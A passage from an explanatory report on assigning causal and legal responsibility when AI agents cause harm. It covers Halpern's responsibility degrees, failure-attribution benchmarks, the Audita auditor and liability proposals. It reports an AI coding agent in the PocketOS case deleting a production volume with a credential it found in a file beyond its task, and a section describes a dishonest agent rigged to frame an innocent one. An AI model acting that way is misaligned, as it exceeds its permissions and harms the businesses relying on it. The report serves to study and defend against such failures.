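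Halpern's 2015 definition gives the same numbers but calculates them differently, as 1 divided by the total number of variables in X and W. In the 11–0 vote, at least six voters would have had to vote differently to change the winner, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Suzy's degree is 1/2 because her throw is a cause only if we hold one other fact fixed.

The degree of responsibility measures only how directly the outcome depended on what someone did. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. They account for knowledge with a separate "degree of blame", which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations a person thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each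 of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. They add that legal arguments may depend on what a person should have known, which is close to foreseeability in negligence.

Beckers (2023) proposes a definition of responsibility in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*. In his definition, an agent is responsible only if it believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. He rejects the Halpern-Pearl definition because he thinks it gets two types of example wrong, and instead uses a variant of the NESS test with its own degrees of responsibility. A court that wanted to calculate responsibility would therefore have to choose a definition first.

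### Programs that look for one culprit

Software engineers work on a narrower version of the problem because they need to know which part of a failed system to repair. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the standard task. It calls a step in a log a "decisive error" if correcting that step would have turned failure into success, which is the but-for test. If several steps qualify, only the earliest counts. Courts, by contrast, treat a later but-for cause as just as much a cause as an earlier one.

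Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. Three experts spent more than 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases. The team then asked language models to identify the agent and step from the logs. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

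Later methods do better. On the same 184 failures, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) correctly identified the agent in 72.3% of cases and the step in 52.7% by first mapping which steps used the results of which others. Gains over rival methods are small on longer logs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested two models on Who&When and on 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps, and beat the best competing method by 1.84 to 3.26 percentage points.

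The highest scores come from a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, and should be read with caution. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 90.86% of the benchmark's cases but in only 27.06% of 218 naturally occurring failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the makers of Who&When Pro inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. That makes the labels reliable, but the insertion can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, reading one step's reasoning at a time, found the inserted error in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the agent systems. In one of those systems, choosing the last step with recorded reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

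A program with a perfect score on these benchmarks still would not settle a lawsuit. In the PocketOS case, the only agent in the log was Cursor's, so the program would identify that agent and the step at which it sent the deletion request. Both facts are undisputed, and the disagreement is about the responsibility of the companies that trained the model, built the application, designed the token and left it in a file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent is sometimes "the wrong causal unit". It advises engineers to rule out faults in the agent's surroundings first, such as a permission mismatch, and to record the cause as unresolved when the evidence fits several explanations.

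### How Audita reaches a verdict

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, want to grade the responsibility of everyone involved instead of searching for one culprit. They designed their system, Audita, mainly for factories and warehouses where AI planners command robots, and where the machine's vendor, the algorithm's supplier and the factory's operator would blame one another after an accident. It can also audit software that does no physical work. In one of their test cases, two planning programs each order a robot to speed up, either order is enough to cause an accident, and the robot comes within half a metre of a worker.

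The analysis depends on a record that the parties must have set up beforehand. Every command is a signed message that names its author, the earlier messages it responds to and its intended effect. An author who cites an earlier message admits to having acted because of it. The system seals the messages in batches so that anyone can detect a later change or deletion. It excludes messages with invalid signatures from the analysis.

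After the accident, the operator defines the harm as a condition that can be checked against the record, here a distance of less than half a metre. Audita follows the citations back from that event and checks whether each command's intended effect occurred and reached the outcome, a check Du and Chen call the production gate. If a safety lock had stopped the second speed-up order from affecting the robot, the gate would remove that order, however dangerous it looked.

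Audita then builds a causal model from the remaining messages and applies Halpern's 2015 definition. Removing either speed-up order alone would not have prevented the accident, but removing both would, so each planner has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If a party sent several messages, Audita uses the highest degree among them. The model also has a variable for each required message that nobody sent, so a supervisor's failure to order a halt can be a cause. Du and Chen prove that this method finds the same causes as the NESS test in models where adding a command can never prevent the harm. Halpern and Wright disagree about how the two approaches compare more generally.

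Audita next replays the incident without the suspected cause and checks whether the risk of harm falls by at least a set margin. If it does not, Audita leaves that cause out of the report.

The report has four parts, modelled on negligence: which duties each party had, which of them it breached, whether and to what degree it caused the outcome, and how serious the harm was. Suppose a sensor detects a worker entering the robot's area, a supervising program fails to send the required halt, and the robot continues with an earlier, proper command. Both the command and the missing halt are but-for causes with degree 1, but only the supervising program breached a duty. A party can also breach a duty without causing anything, for example if a planner skips a required review but a lock stops its command.

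### What the two evaluations measured

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models solving GSM8K, a public set of mathematics problems. A planner assigned the work, three solvers worked in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers under a stated rule, and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen inserted faults, generated three sets of 480 cases, and analysed 145 bad outcomes from them. In 138 of these, the aggregator would have prevented the failure if it had followed its rule. It was therefore a joint cause with a solver, and a method that names only the solver would miss the aggregator's part.

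Each method's error was the total distance between the degrees of responsibility it reported and the correct ones, so 0 is perfect. A language model acting as judge, in the format that Zhang and colleagues had used, had an error of 0.589. Removing one step at a time and checking the outcome gave 0.408. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, gave 0.223. Audita had an error of 0.170 when it could consult the correct answers to the problems. A version that judged each agent only by its own messages, and could therefore run in practice, had an error of 0.159.

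The most informative comparison is with a version of Audita that was not given the parties' duties. Its error was 0.408, the same as for removing one step at a time. The "correct" degrees in this test belong only to parties that breached a duty, so a method that is given the duties has a large advantage. The experiment is good evidence that blaming a single party is often wrong, but much weaker evidence that graded causation improves on the but-for test. Audita's lead over the Shapley value is also modest, at 0.053 for one version and 0.064 for the other, while each method's error varied between the three sets with a standard deviation of 0.030 to 0.042. With the smallest language model, the Shapley value had the lower error, 0.041 against 0.111.

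The second evaluation used CulpaBench, a collection of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a robot facility. Du and Chen based most of its causal patterns on 42 public records of robot accidents. They ran each main pattern 300 times, and Audita's error was 0.000 on every one. The table shows the errors from the language-model judge and from removing one command at a time.

| Pattern | What happens | Correct finding | Judge's error | Error when removing one command |
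|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Two commands would each have caused the accident | Degree 1/2 for each author | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Inert twin | The messages are the same, but a lock stops the second command | Degree 1 for the first author, 0 for the second | 0.017 | 0.667 |
| Preemption | A halt stops one dangerous command, and a later one causes the accident | Degree 1 for the later author, 0 for the earlier | 0.000 | 0.000 |
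| Omission | A supervisor does not send a required halt | The supervisor's omission is a cause and a breach | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Delegation chain | One agent introduces an error and others pass it on | All are causes, but only the first is in breach | 0.500 | 0.000 |

The first two patterns have identical transcripts, so the judge could not tell them apart. It named a single culprit in both, which was right for one and wrong for the other. Audita had the physical record of whether the second command took effect. Du and Chen also tested both systems on 300 accidents that nobody had caused. Audita blamed no one, while the judge named a culprit every time, even though its instructions allowed it to answer "NONE". This is a reason to worry about using a language model as an expert witness.

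Audita's perfect scores are weaker evidence for this view because Du and Chen computed the correct answers from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses, although they used separate software. The scores confirm that the program applies the definition correctly in a simulated world with exact rules, but not that a court should adopt it. Du and Chen have not yet tested the system on physical robots or commercial software.

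Audita's advantage also disappeared when it had only an ordinary log, like the one PocketOS had. On the original Who&When failures, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, below the three judge formats, which scored between 41% and 51%.

### Degrees are not shares

Du and Chen state that degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1 and do not divide legal liability. If four parties each have a degree of 1, for example, a court cannot divide the loss by ordering each to pay 100% of it. In a chain of delegation, every link can have a degree of 1, including an agent that only passed on what it received.

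All four PocketOS failings also have degree 1, because the deletion needed every one of them. A court would therefore learn nothing about the four companies from the formula that it could not learn from the but-for test. The formula distinguishes between parties only when some failures were redundant, and such cases may be rare. Du and Chen found none in their 42 accident records, where every accident that involved several failures had needed all of them. They included redundancy in CulpaBench because legal scholars regard it as a hard case. Redundancy may be more common in software, though, because many copies of one model can make the same mistake.

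When each failure would have been enough to cause the harm, the formula lowers a company's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2 if another company independently commits an equally dangerous failure, and to 1/10 if nine others do. The company's own conduct is no better because others also failed. The degree may be a reasonable measure of how much the outcome depended on the company, but it is a poor measure of what the company deserves to pay.

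A party can also receive no responsibility at all. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of a pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If 120 kilograms are enough to kill the fish, both companies are but-for causes. If 50 are enough, the two are a cause only together. If the threshold is 80, the larger polluter alone is a cause and the smaller one is not part of any cause. Halpern acknowledges that, in law, one would typically want to count the smaller polluter as a contributor.

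### The choice of model

Degrees of responsibility depend on which variables the model contains. In the model where either lightning or a match was enough to burn the forest, the arsonist has degree 1/2. Halpern then adds a variable, B, which is 1 if the match was dropped and there was no lightning, and has the forest burn if there was lightning or B is 1. The fire starts in the same circumstances as before. But the lightning is now a cause by itself, because with B held at its actual value of 0, the forest would not have burned without lightning. The arsonist's degree falls from 1/2 to 0.

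Halpern regards this sensitivity as an advantage. Modellers add the extra variable when they are interested in whether the lightning was responsible, and he argues that people should debate openly which model best represents the world, as lawyers already do informally. This is a fair defence of using the method to organise an argument, but it gives less support to the degree of responsibility that the method calculates. In a lawsuit, each company would hire an expert to build a model, and each expert could apply the formula correctly and reach a different degree. Audita limits the choice of model by building it from the signed messages, but someone still had to decide what counts as a message and what effect each one promises.

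### Replays, gaps in the record and computing time

Du and Chen can rerun an incident exactly only if they control the whole system. They need the same model weights, random seeds and tool versions. They must also run one replay at a time, because sharing the server can change how the computer rounds numbers. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data ran on a commercial model, which a customer cannot control in this way.

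For such models, Audita relies on statistics. It runs the incident n times with the suspected cause and n times without it, and reports the cause only if harm becomes less frequent by at least δ + 2ε. Here δ is the required margin, and

ε = √(ln(4/α) / 2n)

where α is the accepted chance of a false accusation. With α at 5% and 100 runs of each kind, 2ε is about 0.30, so harm would have to become at least 30 percentage points less frequent.

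This is a serious obstacle when an agent fails only rarely. Suppose the same task and the same credential mismatch would lead Cursor's agent to delete the volume in one run in 50. Removing a cause could then reduce the frequency of deletion by at most two percentage points. Even with δ close to zero, it would take about 22,000 runs of each kind to bring 2ε down to that level. With fewer runs, Audita would probably not report a real cause. Du and Chen prefer that mistake to a false accusation, but an injured claimant, who has to prove causation, would not.

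Audita also cannot detect influence that bypasses the recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between agents outside the record, an average of 0.157 of responsibility went undetected, although Audita never shifted it to someone else in 1,200 runs. In the PocketOS case, much of the argument concerns decisions made before the agent's task, such as how Railway designed its tokens and who saved one in a file. A record of messages between agents would not normally include those decisions.

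The computation is fast enough to be practical for incidents in which the production gate leaves no more than about two dozen candidate messages. Halpern proved that deciding whether even a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst cases. Audita's running time roughly doubles with each added candidate, from 0.92 seconds for eight to 62 seconds for fourteen. At that rate, 24 candidates would take about 18 hours, which a court could easily wait for, but 34 would take two years.

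### How to make an innocent party a cause

A dishonest participant can raise another participant's degree of responsibility without forging anything. Suppose the dishonest participant's agent is set up to send a dangerous command whenever it receives a message from the other's agent, citing that message as the reason, and to behave normally otherwise. The other agent sends a routine message, and an accident follows. The accident would not have happened without that message, so the message is a but-for cause and its author has degree 1. Better records cannot solve the problem, because the causal claim is true and a replay confirms it.

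Du and Chen also describe a subtler trick. In their example, an accident would happen whatever the victim did, because a second vehicle is due to enter the same corridor. The attacker keeps that vehicle away, which does not cause the accident but makes it depend entirely on the victim's ordinary command. The accident still happens, and the victim's degree of responsibility rises from 0 to 1.

Neither trick can put an agent in breach if it followed its registered duties, even when others have drawn it into the chain of causes. Du and Chen allow a duty to refer only to a party's own signed messages, the required messages it failed to send and the information it had received. Other parties can influence that information, but they cannot turn a proper response to it into a breach. They also cannot sign messages in the agent's name unless someone has stolen its signing key.

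In 600 simulated incidents, the two tricks raised the victim's degree to 1 every time, but Audita never classified the victim as culpable. It also identified the attacker by showing that the victim's degree would have been lower if the attacker had followed its declared normal conduct. Du and Chen derived the attacks from their own theorems, so the simulations test the software but do not show that it would withstand attacks they did not anticipate. The tricks still matter wherever these degrees are used, because an insurer or court that divided the loss by degree alone would make the victim pay.

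### Who writes the duties

So the causal model does not supply the part of the verdict that protects the innocent. Someone has to register each party's duties in a form that a computer can check, and the choice of duties has large effects. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct in their incidents, findings of culpability changed in 69.8% of them, while the degrees of causation stayed the same.

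In the PocketOS case, Anysphere would have breached a registered duty to hold every destructive request for approval, but might not have breached a duty merely to instruct the model to be careful. Companies that draft their own duties have a reason to choose the weaker one. In negligence cases, by contrast, the court sets the standard of care after hearing what happened, and it can decide that a common industry practice was careless.

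Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the record can clear every agent that followed its duties and also catch every agent whose wrong answer caused harm. An agent sometimes follows every rule, reasons consistently and is still wrong, and the auditor would need to know the right answer to the task to catch the mistake. Audita's report on such an incident lists a cause and a degree of causal responsibility but no breach of duty, so the victim bears the loss.

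## The view that one party should answer for the whole harm

Negligence law can leave the victim of an AI agent without compensation for the same reason. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for these claims if reasonable care cannot remove the danger that agents pose to outsiders. Some lawyers and campaigners think it is not. They would decide before any accident who must pay, so that victims need not investigate every company in the chain. Most would make the model developer strictly liable, so that it would pay however careful it had been.

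Nuclear law already makes one party liable for the whole harm. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, the operator of a nuclear plant compensates the victims of an accident even if a supplier's faulty part caused it, and the victims cannot sue the supplier. The AI proposals are less absolute, and they differ in which harms they cover and whom they exempt.

### Weil's argument for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has developed the argument furthest. In a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he treats harm to third parties as an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people outside it. A developer and its customers share the benefits of a powerful model, but strangers bear part of the risk. If the developer does not have to pay for that risk, it has too little reason to reduce it.

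*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his main paper, gives two reasons why American law does not correct this. Victims have to prove negligence, and the law tightly restricts punitive damages (sums a court awards on top of compensation). In negligence cases, courts usually look for a specific precaution that the defendant failed to take. A victim might prove that a developer skipped a standard safety test, but could hardly prove that it should have invented a safer training method or kept the model off the market. A strictly liable developer would pay in all these cases, so it would have reason to consider every way of reducing the risk, including delay.

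Courts could adopt strict liability without a statute by extending the rule on abnormally dangerous activities. The third *Restatement* applies this rule to uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing frontier AI (the most capable systems) to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He accepts that applying the rule to software development would extend the law considerably, but thinks this would fit the rule's purpose. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this and calls it very unlikely that advanced AI meets the existing definition.

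In the dynamite comparison, the rule makes the blaster strictly liable, not the dynamite's manufacturer. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical manufacturer strictly liable when its toxic product leaked from a railway car, partly because the rule covers dangerous activities rather than dangerous substances. A developer whose model escapes its control during training resembles the blaster. A developer that supplies a model for another company to run is closer to the dynamite manufacturer, unless a court accepts that releasing the model is itself the dangerous activity.

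Even strict liability would not make a developer pay for the worst disasters, because no company or insurer could afford the damages. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk Weil gave in February 2026, outlines his two-part solution. Insurance would be compulsory, and the amount required would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. For the risks that nobody can insure, courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases that arose from the same kind of weakness.

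Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a related accident that costs $10 million. The disaster's expected cost is $1 billion. To make the developer account for that cost, a court would have to add $100 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened. That is 10,000 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution will seldom allow more than nine times. Such damages also depart from the ordinary idea of causation, because the developer would pay for a disaster that it risked but did not cause. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) accepts that liability after the event has limits and considers what other policies would have to accompany it.

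In October 2026, Weil warned that an agent might do something that the law would punish if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The warning fits best when nobody intended the agent's act, which generally rules out a crime, and every company took reasonable care, which rules out negligence. Nobody knows how common such cases will be. The warning does not fit the PocketOS deletion, for example, which had four possible defendants.

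### Four American proposals and a European law

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills in July 2026. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises one, which would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The other, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would apply a state's product liability law to frontier models and make the companies along the chain jointly and severally liable, so that the victim could recover the whole loss from any of them. Neither bill has any force until a legislature passes it. Federal law might also block them, because *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws.

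U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025, a federal product liability bill that has not become law. The newest proposal is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

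The European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to bring, but the European Commission withdrew it in October 2025 (Giessler, 2026).

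| Instrument | Who pays | For what harm | What the claimant must prove | Main defences and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's catastrophe bill | Frontier developers | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | The model caused the harm | Smaller harms fall outside it; care is no defence |
| Institute's product bill | Frontier developers, distributors and deployers | Harm from a defective frontier model | A defect, and that the defendant's conduct was a proximate cause | A developer escapes if it proves that someone else's unforeseeable alteration was the proximate cause |
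| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in limited cases | Injury, property damage, financial or reputational loss, some mental distress | Carelessness, inadequate warnings, a broken warranty or a dangerous defect, and that it was a proximate cause | For strict liability, that a deployer's substantial modification was the sole cause |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Harm caused by their AI agents | The agent caused the harm | Care is no defence |
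| EU directive | Manufacturers, including makers of components, and sometimes importers or sellers | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data | A defect, damage and a causal link | Several, including that science could not yet have revealed the defect |

Only the catastrophe bill and the CLAIM draft would make developers pay without proof of carelessness or a defect. Product liability requires a defect, although it is also often called strict, and a dispute over whether a design was defective can resemble one over whether the designer was careless. For instance, the AI LEAD Act generally requires someone who alleges a defective design to show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative.

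American courts have not consistently treated software as a product, so designating AI as one would settle a dispute. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim proceed over a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide.

### Who the definitions include

A rule that names the responsible party in advance depends on its definitions. The PocketOS deletion is far below the catastrophe bill's threshold. Under the institute's product bill, Anthropic would be the manufacturer if Claude Opus 4.6 counts as a frontier model. Anysphere's standing instructions would not change that, because the bill does not count prompt engineering or routine fine-tuning as alterations that shift responsibility to someone else. Anysphere and PocketOS would both be deployers, a term that covers anyone who integrates or uses the model.

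This bill probably wouldn't cover Railway. The bill's value chain consists of those who design, train, modify, distribute, integrate or deploy the model, and Railway did none of these. It only carried out a command that the model had generated. Yet Railway could have prevented the loss by delaying the deletion. The bill preserves other claims, so a rental business could still sue Railway for negligence, but it would then face the problems that the bill is supposed to solve.

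The AI LEAD Act treats anyone who designs or produces an AI system as a developer, and an application built on a model can be such a system. Anthropic and Anysphere would therefore both be developers, so the rental business could not work out from "the developer pays" which of them to sue. The bill covers financial losses, unlike most negligence law, but only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals can sue under it. An incorporated rental business might therefore have no claim, although the relevant headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer".

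The two product liability bills are also ambiguous about whether one party must pay for the whole harm. The institute's version makes each defendant jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer and deployer who both contributed may be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm" each caused. If a court reads these phrases as limiting how much each company owes, the victim would still have to prove each company's share.

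### Operators under the European directive

The European directive explicitly covers software, whether it is installed on a device or supplied over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the victim can claim from the manufacturers of both the product and the component. This applies only if the component was within the product manufacturer's control, for example because that manufacturer built it into the product. A model developer whose model makes a medical application defective would probably be liable as a component manufacturer.

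The directive also gives victims someone to sue in Europe when the manufacturer is outside the EU. The importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are then liable as well. If neither exists, liability passes to the fulfilment service provider, a company that stores, packs and dispatches the goods. A distributor becomes liable if the victim asks it to identify one of these operators or its own supplier and it fails to do so within a month. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer.

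When several operators are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. A third party's contribution does not reduce what an operator owes the victim. If a hacker exploits a defect in an AI-controlled heating system and the house burns down, the manufacturer cannot reduce the compensation it owes because of the hacker's role, but it can seek a reduction for the victim's own carelessness.

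For a person injured by an AI product, this comes close to making one party answer for the whole harm. But only human beings can claim compensation under the directive, and they cannot claim for property used only for work or data used for professional purposes. A business that merely uses an AI system is not liable under the directive. A rental company in PocketOS's position therefore could not claim compensation under it, and a patient who wanted to sue the hospital that used a defective diagnostic tool, rather than the tool's manufacturer, would need another legal basis.

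### Causation under strict liability

Even under strict liability, someone still has to show that this model caused this harm. In claims about a defect, the but-for test is the same except that the court asks whether the harm would have happened without the defect, rather than without the careless conduct. The rental business's causal argument is almost the same as in a negligence claim.

The catastrophe bill requires no defect, so the court must ask what would have happened without the model, rather than without a particular failing in it. Suppose terrorists use a model to design a pathogen that kills 200 people. The developer could argue that its model made no difference because a competitor's model would have given them the same help. That argument might succeed under the but-for test. It fails under the NESS test if the model's help was a necessary part of the set of conditions that actually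 produced the attack, because the competitor's help was never an actual condition. The choice of causal test could therefore decide whether the developer is liable, however careful it was.

Victims must also find out which model was involved. The institute argues that they cannot be expected to prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. Its catastrophe bill would solve that problem, but it would not help them identify the model behind an anonymous attack or determine which of several cooperating agents started a failure. Naming the defendant in advance cannot fill these gaps, though rules on disclosure and presumptions, which the European directive includes, can help with some of them.

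### Objections and replies

The most direct objection to holding developers liable is that they cannot see or control every deployment. Anthropic did not know that PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file, and could not have removed it. The problem is worse for a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then copy the model, alter it and run it unseen by the developer. Under the institute's catastrophe bill, such a developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any deployment or derivative model for five years after release.

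Supporters can reply that strict liability has never depended on complete control. The tiger's owner pays even if a stranger leaves the gate open. The developer decides whether to release the model, can test it beforehand and can usually restrict what customers do with it, while the victim can do none of this. Desai, in *'Strict liability'*, adds that strict liability is fair because it moves the risk from the public to the companies trying to profit from AI. The reply is persuasive for dangers that come with the model, such as a tendency to get around obstacles by using whatever credentials it finds, but weaker when the danger comes from an unusual use that the developer could neither detect nor prevent.

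Exempting the other parties could also make them careless. Suppose a deployer could spend $1,000 a year on an approval step that removes a 1 in 100 annual chance of a $500,000 loss to strangers. The step prevents an average of $5,000 in losses a year, so it is worth adding. A deployer that would have to pay for the loss has a good reason to add it, but one exempt from liability saves $1,000 a year by leaving it out.

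The AI LEAD Act creates this problem in its rule for dismissing deployers. If the developer is before the court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss a deployer that did not substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. A deployer that carelessly left a token in a file did neither, so it would drop out of the claim under the Act, although a negligence claim under state law might survive. The institute's catastrophe bill has a better solution, which is to exempt deployers and users from its strict liability but leave ordinary negligence claims against them intact.

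In theory, a developer could control careless customers through its contracts, by charging them more or making them reimburse it for accidents. Both of the institute's bills would void such reimbursement clauses, because the institute believes that large developers use them to push liability onto smaller firms with little ability to test or repair a model. Voiding them would protect small deployers from unfair terms, but it would also remove one way to make careless deployers pay for accidents. Developers could still charge higher prices or build approval steps into their products.

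Another fear is that smaller companies and open developers would withdraw. In *How Should AI Liability Work*, Ball warns that tort liability could bring the dynamism of the American software industry to a dramatic halt. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, who thinks that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Frazier also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law because norms for AI are still forming. Strict liability largely avoids this second problem because a court does not need to know what a careful developer would have done.

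Exemptions can address part of the concern about small firms. The catastrophe bill applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which leaves out most startups and universities. The European directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It also allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software company whose component it uses. Such an agreement does not affect the victim's rights.

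An exemption for small firms has its own drawback, because a small company with a dangerous model is the one least able to compensate its victims. Weil's compulsory insurance would deal with that, but a company that could not find affordable insurance would have to stop. Weil could regard this as a success if the price reflected the real danger, but insurers have few past disasters from which to calculate a price. Much of the benefit of a model also goes to people other than its developer, so making developers pay for every harm could discourage useful models as well as dangerous ones.

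### Making the deployer answer instead

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) proposes treating an AI agent as the agent of the person or organisation that deploys it. A company is liable for inaccuracies by the human writers it hires, and it must honour contracts that an employee signs in its name. Schneier argues that if the same rules did not apply to AI, businesses would have a reason to replace staff with it to escape responsibility for mistakes. His example is Air Canada, which refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal sided with the passenger.

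This proposal would close the gap that the UK taskforce left when it declined to extend vicarious liability to AI. It also helps victims, who usually know which business they dealt with but not which model it used. But a small deployer may be unable to pay for a serious accident or to recover the money from its suppliers, and it cannot retrain the model. Schneier's proposal is most convincing when the deployer chose to replace its own staff with an agent. It is less convincing when a hidden fault in one model harms the customers of a thousand deployers.

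Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, would go further and protect developers. Her RISE Act covers AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. NBC News quoted her as saying that these professionals are "ultimately responsible" for their advice and decisions. A developer that published documentation about its model would be immune from certain claims unless it had acted recklessly or engaged in wilful misconduct. As introduced in the U.S. Senate, the bill gives the developer 30 days to update the documentation after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way the product can fail. A developer that misses the deadline can lose its immunity if the omission proximately causes a later harm. A doctor would therefore bear the risk of a fault that only the developer could repair, though the developer would have to disclose what it knew.

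Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes a plan by Hawley, who also sponsors the AI LEAD Act, to divide responsibility in a bill about hacking by agents. AI companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. This gives both sides a reason to take care, but it also returns the victim to the original problem, because someone must work out whether the design or the deployment was to blame, and recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness.

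A no-fault compensation scheme could pay victims quickly without deciding which company was at fault. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) considers such schemes alongside liability and conditional immunity, and suggests exploring combinations of the three. The scheme's administrators would still have to decide whether an AI system caused the loss, and lawmakers would have to decide who paid into the scheme. If every developer paid the same rate regardless of its safety record, the scheme would give developers little reason to prevent accidents.

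## When several failures would each have been enough

Each failure in the PocketOS case was a but-for cause of the deletion, because the deletion would not have happened without it. If two failures had each been enough to cause the deletion on its own, neither would have been a but-for cause, because the other would still have caused it. Lawyers call this overdetermination, and it also occurs when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have burned down alone.

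Harm that any one of several failures would have caused is a problem for all three views. Defenders of existing law need a rule that judges already accept. A causal model assigns each of two sufficient causes a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but a court must first accept that a party can be liable when its failing made no difference. Even a strictly liable developer can argue that the harm would have happened without its product.

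### Fires that merge

The leading cases concern sparks from steam locomotives. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the plaintiff's evidence was that an engine had started a fire in a bog near his land in August 1918, and that the fire smouldered until it flared up on October 12 and burned his property. The railway blamed other large fires that were sweeping north-eastern Minnesota that day. The trial judge told the jury that, if the fires had merged, the railway was liable as long as its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. Minnesota's Supreme Court approved this instruction. It declined to follow an 1898 Wisconsin decision that seemed to excuse a railway whenever its fire had joined another fire for which nobody was responsible and which would have done the same damage alone.

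Wisconsin's Supreme Court took up the problem again in *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927). A locomotive had started a fire north-east of Kingston's property, and a fire of unknown origin approached from the north-west. The fires joined 940 feet north of the property and then burned it, though either alone would have done so. The court held the railway liable for the entire loss, because otherwise each of two wrongdoers could avoid liability by blaming the other, and the owner would recover nothing. The court would have excused the railway if its fire had joined one of natural origin, such as lightning, or one so large that it swallowed up the railway's fire. But the railway had to prove one of these exceptions, and it had not.

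Section 27 of the third *Restatement* turns these results into a general rule for physical harm. If each of several acts would, without the others, have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. A court following this rule applies the but-for test to each act as if the others had not happened, so each of two merging fires passes. The drafters apply the rule even if only one act was wrongful, which goes further than *Kingston*.

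### Causes that are not enough alone

The wording of § 27 seems to leave out a party whose act could not have done the harm without help. A comment to the section addresses this with an example in which three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain road. Any two of them could push it over the low kerb, but one could not. No single push was necessary, because the other two would have been enough. The comment treats all three people as causes because each push was a necessary part of at least one sufficient pair, which is in substance the NESS test.

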